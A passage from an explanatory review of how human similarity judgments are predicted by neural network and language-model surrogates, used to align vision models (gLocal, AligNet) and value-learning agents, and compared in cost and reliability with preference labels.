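The simplest way to use a pretrained network is to run each picture through it and take the cosine between the resulting vectors for each pair. A network's accuracy at recognising objects is a poor guide to how well it will predict people's ratings. The two correlated at only 0.26 across the picture networks that Marjieh and colleagues tested.

A method called DimPred improves on this by using human judgments that already exist. It starts from the 49 dimensions that SPoSE found in the early batch of THINGS answers. For new pictures, it works in two steps:

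1. Predict each picture's value on each dimension from the network's activations, which are the numbers the network produces for that picture. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for picture i, the prediction for dimension f is $\hat{x}_{if} = w_f \cdot a_i + b_f$. The weights $w_f$ and $b_f$ come from a regression on the THINGS pictures.
2. Calculate the similarities $\hat{S}_{ij}$ from the predicted values as SPoSE does, then average the probability that people would keep i and j together over every possible third picture k:

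$$\text{similarity}(i,j) = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} \frac{e^{\hat{S}_{ij}}}{e^{\hat{S}_{ij}} + e^{\hat{S}_{ik}} + e^{\hat{S}_{jk}}}.$$

In the earlier SPoSE example, the model predicted that 79% of people would group the dog with the lizard when the third picture was a toaster, and 21% would when it was a wolf. If the toaster and the wolf were the only other pictures, the similarity of dog and lizard would be the average of the two percentages, or 0.50.

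The combined predictions of eight networks correlated at up to 0.90 with human similarities for new sets of 48 varied pictures, and at up to 0.84 for older sets on which people had done other similarity tasks. Adding people's ratings of the new pictures on all 49 dimensions did not significantly improve the combined predictions.

Within a single category, such as only animals or only furniture, the individual networks reached at most 0.54, and combining them helped only slightly. Comparing activations directly often did better. The likely cause is that the random questions in the THINGS data rarely compare three animals or three chairs. DimPred can therefore replace human judges for a broad collection of photographs, but not for distinctions within a category, such as between breeds of dog.

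### Language models as participants

Language models can answer as many similarity questions as a researcher can afford to run. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgments from models about sets of three THINGS objects, as many as the human collection contains. The fitted maps had 66 dimensions, which people could interpret, and grouped objects much as human maps do. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to human ones but not identical. Xinhua (2025) reports that models that accept pictures as well as text matched people's choices better. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had models rate pairs instead, to map the models' internal geometry.

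The human THINGS map also has 66 dimensions, but having the same number of dimensions is weak evidence that the concepts match. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, calculated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the activations of the image-recognition network VGG-16. They found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. But when two experts labelled the dimensions, most of the human ones concerned what things are, such as food, while far more of the network's concerned how things look, such as round or green. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance.

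General ability also does not guarantee human-like answers. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave each of 77 open models 35,000 triplet comparisons of 128 objects. They then rotated and rescaled each model's map to fit the human map, and measured how much of the human map's variance it explained.

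Training a model to follow instructions was the best predictor of a human-like map. For one version of OLMo, an open model, the share of variance explained was 0.30 before instruction training and 0.41 after that and later training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did worse than some open models with much lower scores on standard benchmarks. fastText, a far smaller and older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well. Researchers should therefore choose a surrogate by testing it on human similarity judgments rather than by its leaderboard rank.

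The format may explain part of the remaining gap, since people had judged photographs and the models received only words. Other evidence suggests that language models also lack some sensory knowledge. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), similarities from a language model predicted people's THINGS answers less accurately than the noise ceiling allows, and the model diverged from people on visual dimensions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on about 4,442 words and found that the models failed to recover features tied to the senses and to movement.

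### The Aligned Machine benchmark

Search engines and recommendation systems already use embedding models, which turn words or pictures into lists of numbers, to measure how similar things are. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) tested 12 of these models against 2,875 judgments from 115 volunteers. Each question showed two pairs, such as a dog and a spoon versus a lizard and a lamp, and asked which pair was more alike.

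The seven text models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons between words, where guessing would give 50%. The five multimodal models, which handle both pictures and words, averaged 52% to 57%. They did best when comparing pictures with pictures and worst when comparing words with words.

These scores are low, but people hardly agreed with one another either. On the 161 comparisons that exactly two people judged, the two gave the same answer only 52.8% of the time. This implies that about 62% of people choose the more popular answer (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53), so even a perfect model could match only about 62% of individual answers to such questions. Nearly all of these comparisons must have paired pictures with words, because the other kinds had about ten judgments each. The multimodal models scored 52% to 56% on comparisons of pictures with words, about 6 to 10 percentage points below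 that limit.

Agreement is probably low because Li and colleagues paired words at random, so many questions ask people to choose between two pairs that have little in common. Embedding models agree only partly with people on the benchmark, but the benchmark can't show how much of the disagreement is due to the models.

### The circularity objection

Suppose a researcher wants to correct a vision model that identifies wolves by the snow behind them. A surrogate built on a similar network may also treat a wolf in a forest as unlike a wolf in snow, in which case training the vision model on the surrogate's answers would reinforce the mistake. Collecting more answers from the surrogate wouldn't remove its bias. The 20 million choices that Mahner and colleagues calculated gave a precise map of VGG-16, including its bias towards appearance.

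Fitting the surrogate to human data removes only some errors. DimPred calculates its dimensions from a network's activations, so two pictures with the same activations get the same predicted values, however different they seem to people. Fitting can increase the weight of a distinction that the activations represent weakly, but it can't restore one that they have lost. The same limit applies to AligNet, whose teacher model is a surrogate of this kind.

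The objection is weaker when the surrogate and the model being corrected make different mistakes. Image networks give too much weight to appearance, while language models contain too little information about it. A language model may therefore help correct a vision model that treats a lizard as more like a leaf than like a dog, even if the language model's judgments of colour are poor. The gain Marjieh and colleagues got from combining the two kinds of model suggests that each contains information the other lacks. Chong, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* that language models capture the meaning behind people's similarity judgments better than vision models do. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing the models with predicted brain activity.

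Using one language model to correct another is harder to defend, since both learned from similar text. Measuring whether a model's concepts match people's requires human judgments, because comparing the model with another model would only show how far the two agree.

### Having people check the surrogate

A hybrid design uses a model to answer most questions and people to answer a small set chosen to test the model. This makes sense only for large collections of items, because people can answer enough questions about a small collection quickly. For 30 items, Suresh and colleagues fitted a map to 3,240 human answers, and it predicted new answers 75% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. At 2.4 seconds per answer, collecting that many takes just over two hours.

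Checking a surrogate against human answers costs little compared with a full collection. Estimating its accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 385 answers to different questions. Separate estimates for 20 categories would take 7,700 answers, or about $130 in pay at $12 an hour and five seconds per answer. Putting each question to five people, to estimate a noise ceiling as well, raises this to about $640. Most of the questions should cover cases where the surrogate is likely to fail, such as comparisons within a category or questions on which an image network and a language model disagree. The rest should be chosen at random, because only a random sample gives a fair estimate of overall accuracy.

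The random answers can also correct the surrogate's averages. The corrected average is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{h}_{\text{checked}} - \bar{s}_{\text{checked}}),$$

where s stands for the surrogate's predictions and h for people's answers. Suppose the surrogate predicts that people will keep the dog and the lizard together in 60% of all questions that include both. On a random sample of those questions, it predicts 58% but people do so only 48% of the time. The corrected figure is 50%. This fixes the average for one pair, but it doesn't show which third items caused the error, and every other pair would need its own sample.

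A random check will probably miss some rare errors. For example, a random sample of 400 THINGS questions has only about a 5% chance of including one whose objects all come from a given category of 93 objects. Looking for disagreement between two surrogates misses questions that both get wrong in the same way. Checking a surrogate against the majority answer can't show whether it represents people who disagree with the majority.

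A surrogate that passes may still fail under other conditions. Suresh and colleagues found that language models' answers changed a good deal from task to task, so matching people on odd-one-out questions is only weak evidence that a model will match them on ratings. Each new version of the model or new kind of item needs a new check. A researcher who tries many surrogates and keeps the one with the best score should test it again on fresh answers, since its score will be partly luck. Participants who let an AI agent answer for them would also make the surrogate look more human than it is.

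## What human similarity data changes in an AI system

Researchers can use human similarity judgments to change a model as well as to test it. They have mostly changed vision models, which then group pictures more like people do and often learn new categories from fewer examples. There is much less evidence that human-like similarity helps a system learn values, and most of it comes from simple learning programs that chose among 50 described actions.

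### Adjusting a network's output

The cheapest method leaves the network alone and changes only the list of numbers x that it produces for each picture. A linear transform turns x into

$$x' = Wx + b,$$

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants. Software chooses W and b so that the dot products between the new lists predict people's odd-one-out answers, using the same softmax formula as SPoSE. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* had already found that a transform fitted to one set of human judgments also brought networks closer to people on other sets.

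But a transform can also damage a network's representations. The THINGS answers mostly compare unrelated objects, so fitting W to them rewards separating animals from furniture but not keeping two breeds of dog apart. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures to captions. After a plain transform, only 12% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour.

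Their alternative, gLocal, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\|W - \bar{w}I\|^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of people's answers. The second grows when pictures that used to be close neighbours move apart. The third pulls W towards $\bar{w}I$, a plain rescaling that would leave all relative distances unchanged. With gLocal, 76% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour. The table gives the results for one large version of CLIP.

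| Measure | Original | Plain transform | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's THINGS answers | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Accuracy after five examples per category | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Score for detecting pictures that don't belong | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

The two transforms match human similarity judgments almost equally well, yet one lowered the network's accuracy at learning new categories by 20 points and the other raised it by two. Agreement with human judgments alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has improved.

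The gains seem to depend on what people answered. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted gLocal to deliberately wrong answers, the network stayed the same or got substantially worse. gLocal also did little for networks that had learned only from ImageNet's labels, except on tasks with broad categories. The researchers suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use, and a linear transform can't add them.

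### How AligNet retrains a network

Retraining the whole network could add missing concepts, but the 1,854 pictures in THINGS are too few to do this well. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that powerful vision models quickly overfit to such a small dataset and lose many of their earlier skills. When Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained two networks this way, nearly every setting made them worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example.

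AligNet solves this by having a surrogate answer questions about many more pictures. It works in five steps:

1. **Fit a teacher.** The researchers take SigLIP-So400m, another network that learned from pictures and text, and fit a linear transform to the THINGS data. They use VICE's estimates of how likely people are to give each answer, so the teacher also learns where people disagree. Its accuracy on THINGS rises from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling that they put at 66.7%.
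2. **Group new pictures.** The teacher converts 1.28 million ImageNet pictures into lists of numbers. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts them into 500 clusters of similar pictures.
3. **Make new questions.** Software draws 10 million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
4. **Answer them.** The teacher gives each of the three possible answers a probability. These probabilities are called soft labels.
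5. **Train the students.** Other vision networks adjust all their weights until their own probabilities match the teacher's.

If the teacher's probabilities for one question are p and the student's are q, the student's penalty is

$$\sum_{\text{answers}} p \log\frac{p}{q} \;+\; \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.$$

The second term discourages the student's weights θ from moving far from their starting values θ₀, which helps the student retain what it has already learned. Suppose that, for a dog, a lizard and a toaster, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.79 to pairing the dog with the lizard, 0.17 to the dog with the toaster, and 0.04 to the lizard with the toaster. A student that assigns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a first term of about 0.36, while one that matches the teacher has a first term of zero. Training on a single "correct" answer would instead push the student towards certainty, even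 though about a fifth of people would choose a different pair.

Student models trained on questions about random sets of three pictures were consistently worse than those trained on sets drawn from clusters. Sets based on ImageNet's own labels worked about as well as clusters, so clustering is mainly useful for pictures without labels.

### What AligNet improved

The published version in *Nature* reports large gains in agreement with people. On the coarse questions in Levels, which compare three different kinds of thing, the students matched the majority answer 66–69% of the time, up from 36–57% before training. The correlation between their uncertainty and how long people took to answer these questions also rose, from almost zero to about 0.5.

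Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the students were better at ordinary vision tasks. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On a set of pet photographs, one network's accuracy rose 2.7-fold. The students also did better on every BREEDS test, where a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and Schnauzers and be tested on poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that vision models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

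Making a network bigger doesn't reliably produce the same improvement. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, compared versions of DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. The version with 304 million trainable parameters recognised concrete categories such as swans from one example 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the 22-million version. On broader categories such as birds, the larger version scored 53% and the smaller one 54%.

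Chen and colleagues supplied the missing structure from brain scans instead of similarity answers, which raised agreement with people's THINGS answers from 43.7% to 49.9%. AligNet's student models reached 59–63%, but they had the advantage of a teacher model fitted to THINGS answers.

### How much the human answers contributed

AligNet's gains could come from the human data or from the strong teacher network, since a student learns from both. To separate the two, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the training with a teacher that had not been trained on the THINGS answers. The table shows how well five networks of the same size agree with people on Levels. ViT-B learned from ImageNet labels, CapPa from writing captions, the two DINO networks from pictures alone, and SigLIP from matching pictures with text.

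| Network | Coarse: original | Teacher without human data | AligNet | Fine: original | Teacher without human data | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |

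The human answers added 10 to 19 points on coarse questions, but only 3 to 7 on fine ones, such as which of three dogs is the odd one out. That fits the THINGS data, where the three items compared are rarely of the same kind. For ViT-B, nearly two thirds of the improvement on coarse questions came from the teacher network and would have happened without human answers.

Human judgments contributed even less to one-shot learning. Students of the human-aligned teacher did significantly better than students of the unaligned one, but the researchers attribute most of the improvement over the original networks to the teacher and the training method. A developer who only wants a network that learns from few examples could get much of AligNet's benefit without paying anyone for similarity judgments. Those judgments matter most for making the network's broad categories match people's.

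Human similarity data also can't replace ordinary visual training. A network trained from random weights only on AligNet's questions did almost as well as the others on some BREEDS tests, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP.

### Where alignment did nothing or made things worse

Stronger networks gained less from AligNet. SigLIP2, a newer network than SigLIP, still improved on most one-shot and BREEDS tests. On altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, though, AligNet's effect was negligible or harmful. The original SigLIP networks got slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy pictures and artistic renderings such as sketches, plausibly because information about categories, such as that a lizard is an animal, doesn't help a network recognise a blurred picture.

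Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested purely visual similarity, using small image patches with various distortions. Most student models improved slightly at predicting which patch people would find closer to the original. DINOv1 got slightly worse on one half of the test, and DINOv2 showed no significant change. For ratings of similarity among fruits, furniture and vegetables, AligNet differed little from the simpler alternatives.

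Muttenthaler and colleagues note that perfect agreement with human similarity judgments may not be desirable, because people contradict themselves and differ across cultures. Their teacher model can't represent such differences because it gives each pair of pictures one fixed similarity for everybody.

### Learning human values from a similarity table

None of the vision results involve values. The most direct test of values is by Wynn and colleagues, who wrote 50 short descriptions of actions based on an existing dataset of moral scenarios. The actions range from stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper to asking a police officer for directions.

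The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific and paid them $12 an hour. Half rated the similarity of 140 pairs of actions each, on a scale from 0 to 100, which gave about 23 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The other half rated the actions on one of ten scales, with 20 people per scale. The scales were morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on social status, and effect on popularity. Difficulty is not really a value, but including it proved informative.

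A simple learning program, or agent, then had to learn one scale by trial and error. On each of 1,000 turns, it saw ten random actions and picked one. Its reward was the average human rating of that action, plus a little random noise. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, because the agent learns only about the option it picks, like a gambler choosing between slot machines.

The agent also received a table k of similarities between actions, which it couldn't change. It estimated the value of an action x as

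$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x),$$

where the x_i are the actions it had tried and the α_i are weights that it learned from the rewards. A low reward for stealing a quarter therefore lowered its estimate for everything that the table listed as similar. Methods that work from a table of similarities in this way are called kernel methods.

Each agent learned from 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Its table came from one of 20 language models, of which 16 were embedding models and four were versions of GPT that rated how related two actions were. Wynn and colleagues measured representational alignment as the rank correlation between a model's table and people's, and ran each model 100 times. Alignment was low for every model, ranging from 0.06 to 0.40.

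The table shows the results for the 25 new actions. A "bad" choice is one that people rated below 50. The last two columns come from a control experiment, which compared people's similarity table with one based only on the length of each description.

| Scale | Correlation of alignment with reward | Correlation of alignment with bad choices | Bad choices per 1,000, human table | Bad choices per 1,000, length table |
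|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 | 18 | 438 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 | 32 | 552 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 | 266 | 641 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.66 | 268 | 572 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 | 410 | 562 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.58 | 75 | 561 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 | 75 | 547 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 | 3 | 430 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.22 | 398 | 578 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 | 144 | 574 |

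For nine of the ten scales, agents with more human-like tables earned more and made fewer bad choices, even though people had rated only how similar the actions were, without reference to any of these scales. But an agent with people's own table made a bad choice about 40% of the time for compassion and enjoyability.

For difficulty, the more human-like tables did worse. Wynn and colleagues say this result is not statistically significant, but they count a correlation of 0.13 elsewhere as significant. With 20 models, a correlation that small could not meet their threshold of p < 0.0001, so the calculation must have treated repeated runs of the same model as separate evidence, which makes all the p-values too small. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities to follow a shared idea of similarity.

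Alignment mattered less while the agents were still learning, when its correlation with reward ranged from 0.08 to 0.36. One likely reason is that an agent can learn 25 nearly noise-free scores by trying each action, whatever values its table contains. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, better-aligned agents made slightly more bad choices during this phase. According to the researchers, these were mostly actions rated just below 50, and the same agents made far fewer severely bad choices.

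In another test, the researchers moved each embedding model's table step by step towards the human one, and performance improved for every model. This is better evidence that alignment helps than a comparison of 20 models, which differ in many other ways. The control experiment also included an agent whose reward was the length of the description. While learning, it did better with the length table than with the human one, so human similarity doesn't help with every goal.

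### The mathematical argument and its limits

Wynn and colleagues explain their results with Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that predicts the value of a new action from known ones:

$$\hat{y} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y.$$

Here y holds the known values, K the similarities among the known actions, and K_* their similarities to the new one. Suppose there are two known actions with similarity p to each other, and the new action has the same similarity g to both. If each action's similarity to itself is 1, the prediction is

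$$\hat{y} = \frac{g\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + p}.$$

Suppose stealing a bicycle has a value of −3, stealing a quarter has a value of −1, and the similarity between them, p, is 0.5. If people give stealing candy a similarity, g, of 0.6 to each, its predicted value is −1.6. An agent that sets g to 0.1 instead predicts −0.27 and treats stealing candy as nearly harmless. An agent that has g right but sets p to 0, an equally large mistake, predicts −2.4. Its error is 0.8, compared with 1.33 for the agent that has g wrong.

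The formula suggests that an agent needs to know how new actions relate to known ones more than how known ones relate to each other. The experimental results supported this. For morality, alignment had a correlation of 0.77 with reward on new actions when the researchers measured it only between new and known actions, and 0.50 when they measured it only among known actions.

A second part of the argument concerns how quickly errors grow. If two similarity tables have the same variance σ², averages of zero and a correlation of ρ, the typical gap between their entries is

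$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the gap between a model and people is 0.45σ. It is 1.10σ at 0.4 and 1.37σ at 0.06. By this measure, the most human-like of the 20 models was only a fifth closer to people than the least human-like. Raising alignment from 0.9 to 1 would reduce the gap more than four times as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5.

To extend the argument to many actions, the researchers assume that every new action is equally similar to every known one. Under that assumption, the formula can show how errors grow, but it predicts the same value for all new actions, so it can't show whether an agent would distinguish a theft from a gift.

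The argument also measures the agent's error by comparing it with an agent that uses people's similarity table, when the comparison should be with the values people hold. If people consider two actions similar but value them very differently, as with keeping a dog and keeping a wolf, an agent that copies their similarity judgments perfectly will still get those values wrong.

An inaccurate similarity table can be worse than none. In more than 2,300 simulated runs, Wynn and colleagues corrupted a table based on the true moral scores by varying amounts. Below a certain level of alignment, the agents did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity and learns about each action separately.

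The study doesn't compare the costs of the two kinds of rating, but the similarity table took 28,000 answers, while directly rating all 50 actions took 1,000 answers per scale, or 10,000 for all ten. Direct ratings were cheaper, and they covered every action, so the agent didn't have to predict any values. With as many answers per question as before, adding one more action would take about 1,150 similarity answers, compared with 200 direct ratings on the ten scales. Similarity data can save money only if people don't have to compare every pair, for example because a model fills in most of the table.

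### Robots that ask which movements are alike

SIRL, the robot-learning method by Bobu and colleagues, avoids filling in the full table of similarity judgments by training a network on a sample of similarity questions. The network can then represent movements that nobody has judged. People tend to call two movements different if even one relevant feature changes, such as the height of the mug, and similar if all those features match, even when the robot's joints move quite differently. Their answers therefore help the network keep the relevant features and ignore the rest.

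In simulations and a user study, representations learned this way generalised better than those learned without human input or directly from task examples, though Bobu and colleagues describe them as far from perfect. The result is closer to practical value learning than the bandit experiment is, because the robot uses the representation to learn what a particular person wants. But it concerns a few physical features, such as height and distance, which are much easier to define than fairness or compassion.

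### What is known about language models

Researchers have used human similarity data to change the representations in vision models and have measured the effects. The evidence for language models is mostly correlational. In the main bandit experiment, the language models supplied fixed similarity tables and did not learn.

Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models play the game directly. Each model read a list of past actions and rewards, then chose the next action. Better-aligned models earned slightly more (correlation 0.10) and made slightly fewer immoral choices (correlation −0.16). Developers had already trained these models extensively on human preferences, and most of the models averaged fewer than one immoral choice, so the task was too easy to show whether better alignment would help.

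Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that AligNet's approach could also work for text. Language models learn mainly to tell likely next words from unlikely ones, which may teach them little about how distant concepts relate. The researchers didn't test this, but they did give the Levels questions to two of Google's multimodal models. The better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people on 61% of the coarse questions, while the much smaller AligNet students agreed on 66–69%. On the fine questions it also scored 61%, about the same as the students. Any gap that similarity data could close in such models is therefore probably in the broad categories, and is much smaller than in older image classifiers.

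An experiment on language models would need the same control as AligNet. Researchers could train one copy of a model on human similarity judgments about actions, and another on the same number of judgments from a model without human data. They could then penalise both copies for one kind of theft and see which other acts each avoids. Without the second copy, they couldn't tell whether an improvement came from people's answers or from the extra training.

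## Similarity judgments and preference labels for the same money

A developer buying similarity judgments could spend the same money on preference labels, which directly record what people want from a system. Similarity judgments are therefore worth buying only if they are cheaper or more reliable, or if they produce a map that reduces the number of preference labels needed later. A map can do that only if people's preferences vary along the dimensions they use to judge similarity.

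### What each answer costs

Most of the cost of an answer is paying people for the time they spend looking and reading. The estimates below assume that people read four words a second, take three seconds to choose, and earn $12 an hour before fees. The estimates for pictures assume five seconds per answer, as in the budget for a THINGS-sized collection.

| What people compare | Preference label (two items) | Odd-one-out judgment (three items) | Labels for $10,000 | Judgments for $10,000 |
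|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Actions described in eight words | 7 seconds | 9 seconds | 429,000 | 333,000 |
| Chatbot answers of 200 words | 103 seconds | 153 seconds | 29,000 | 20,000 |

Odd-one-out judgments of pictures cost about a twentieth as much as preference labels for chatbot answers because pictures are quick to look at. For the same written material, a preference label is cheaper because there is less to read. The advantage of similarity data is that people can judge short phrases or pictures that stand for whole categories, while a preference label usually concerns one particular output that somebody has to read in full.

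Careful preference labels take even longer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to check facts with a search engine and to have a language model run any code. If each label takes ten minutes, it costs $2, and $10,000 buys only 5,000 labels.

For $10,000, a developer could get 600,000 odd-one-out judgments of pictures, which yield 1.2 million triplet comparisons. That is enough to map about 1,300 items in five dimensions, even at the rate for the molecules, nearly 26 times dn log n. The same money would buy about 29,000 preference labels for chatbot answers. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu and colleagues used 4,000 labelled pairs to train a model towards a single value, so 29,000 would cover seven values. That estimate is optimistic, because they selected pairs from six existing datasets in which one output clearly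 fitted the value better. Many freshly collected pairs would be less useful.

### How much of the labelling AI now does

The Skywork collection contains 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, of which the researchers kept 26 million to train reward models. People checked only a small part of it. The first stage ran in eight rounds:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models.
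2. Test it on pairs labelled by people.
3. For each of those pairs, find similar unverified ones. The software retrieves eight if the reward model chose wrongly, and fewer if it was right and confident. For example, it retrieves two if the model gave the human choice a probability of 0.75.
4. Have language models label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed the rest without human annotation. Every pair that originally came with a human label went into the first stage, so roughly 96% of the final 26 million pairs never had one. Annotators could consult language models as long as they made the final judgment themselves, so even the human labels involved some AI.

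When the researchers removed parts of the process to see what each contributed, they found that human annotation was still important to the result. A developer who follows this approach would buy a small, carefully checked set of labels to guide and test the AI labelling. The developer of a similarity surrogate would do much the same. Step 3 also depends on similarity, which the researchers measured with an embedding model, so human similarity judgments might improve the choice of pairs to label.

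### Using old answers for new purposes

The Skywork collection shows that developers can reuse preference pairs on a large scale, although the researchers discarded 14 million. Developers can also reuse pairs to answer a different question from the original one, as in the single-value training described above. Liu and colleagues found enough suitable pairs in public data for 49 of the 66 values they wanted to study. However, they mainly reused the text of the outputs, since the original annotators had not been asked about most of these values.

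A similarity map is easier to apply to new preferences because it doesn't rank anything. Researchers have already used the THINGS answers to fit several kinds of map and to train vision models. But each new value still requires some ratings or preference labels, and in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, rating all 50 actions directly was cheaper than building the similarity table. Similarity data becomes more economical as the number of values or people grows, if the same map suits them all.

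### Agreement on a common scale

An agreement rate of 68% means different things for odd-one-out judgments and preference labels, because people who guess match a given answer a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. If a is the agreement and k the number of options, the gain over chance is

$$g = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

The gain, which is agreement rescaled to account for chance, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The THINGS noise ceiling of about 68%, on a choice among three options, gives a gain of 0.52. The same ceiling on a choice between two outputs would give 0.36, and matching THINGS would require a ceiling of 76%. The difference in information is larger. If 68% of people choose the favourite on every question and the rest divide evenly, an answer carries about 0.36 bits with three options and 0.10 bits with two.

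Published agreement figures for preference labels can be misleadingly high. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of around a million choices between AI-generated images, 12,487 training pairs had labels from more than one user, and the users disagreed on only 701 of them (94.4% agreement). Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAL* that this agreement partly reflects strict instructions about what to prefer. They add that a dataset of summaries included only annotators who agreed well enough with the researchers.

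Pick-a-Pic's validation and test sets give further reason for doubt. They contain 2,714 pairs labelled by different users, with no disagreements. At the training set's disagreement rate there would have been about 150, so somebody probably filtered them out.

It is therefore safer to compare how well models predict people's answers. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model matched people's choices 70.6% of the time on a benchmark of human preferences. PAL, a method for learning from people with different preferences, reached 71.1% accuracy on Pick-a-Pic and at most 59.7% on the summaries.

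| Figure | Options | Raw rate | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS noise ceiling | 3 | 68% | 0.52 |
| SPoSE predicting THINGS answers | 3 | 64.1% | 0.46 |
| Skywork model predicting human preferences | 2 | 70.6% | 0.41 |
| PAL predicting Pick-a-Pic choices | 2 | 71.1% | 0.42 |
| PAL predicting choices between summaries | 2 | 59.7% | 0.19 |
| Two users agreeing on a Pick-a-Pic pair | 2 | 94.4% | 0.89 |

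By this measure, similarity judgments are slightly more predictable than most of these preference labels. The difference could easily reverse with other items, since the noise ceiling for odd-one-out judgments alone ranged from 62% to 89% in Levels.

Whether high agreement is the goal also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may apply the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or decide on behalf of the public how a system should behave. Agreement is a sensible check when annotators stand in for the designers, but when they represent a population, their disagreement is part of the result. Similarity data collected to learn how people in general group things is evidence about a population, so checking whether each person gives the same answer twice is a better test of its quality.

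### Whether preference labels record preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators have no stable preference to report. They compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 35.7%.

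One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100, and the same request in different words at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues call the greeting ratings non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no opinion but answered anyway. They call the reactor ratings constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

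The overall PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was more harmful, so people should have rated the two differently. On the three pairs with the same meaning, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. Both datasets also use ratings, so their figures don't show how often a preference label would flip. Someone who rates an answer 87 one day and 54 the next may still prefer it to the alternative on both days.

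Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, so the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the result instead of averaging out. The rating scale may explain part of this difference, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random from a small group would also reverse some close votes. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

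Even a stable preference may have little to do with values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, had a language model classify the reasons people gave for their preferences in PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% fluency (a comment could give several reasons). People didn't consistently mention values more often when the two answers differed more in the values they expressed. The share was 5.7% for the quarter of pairs with the most similar values and 10.4% for the quarter with the least similar, but higher in between.

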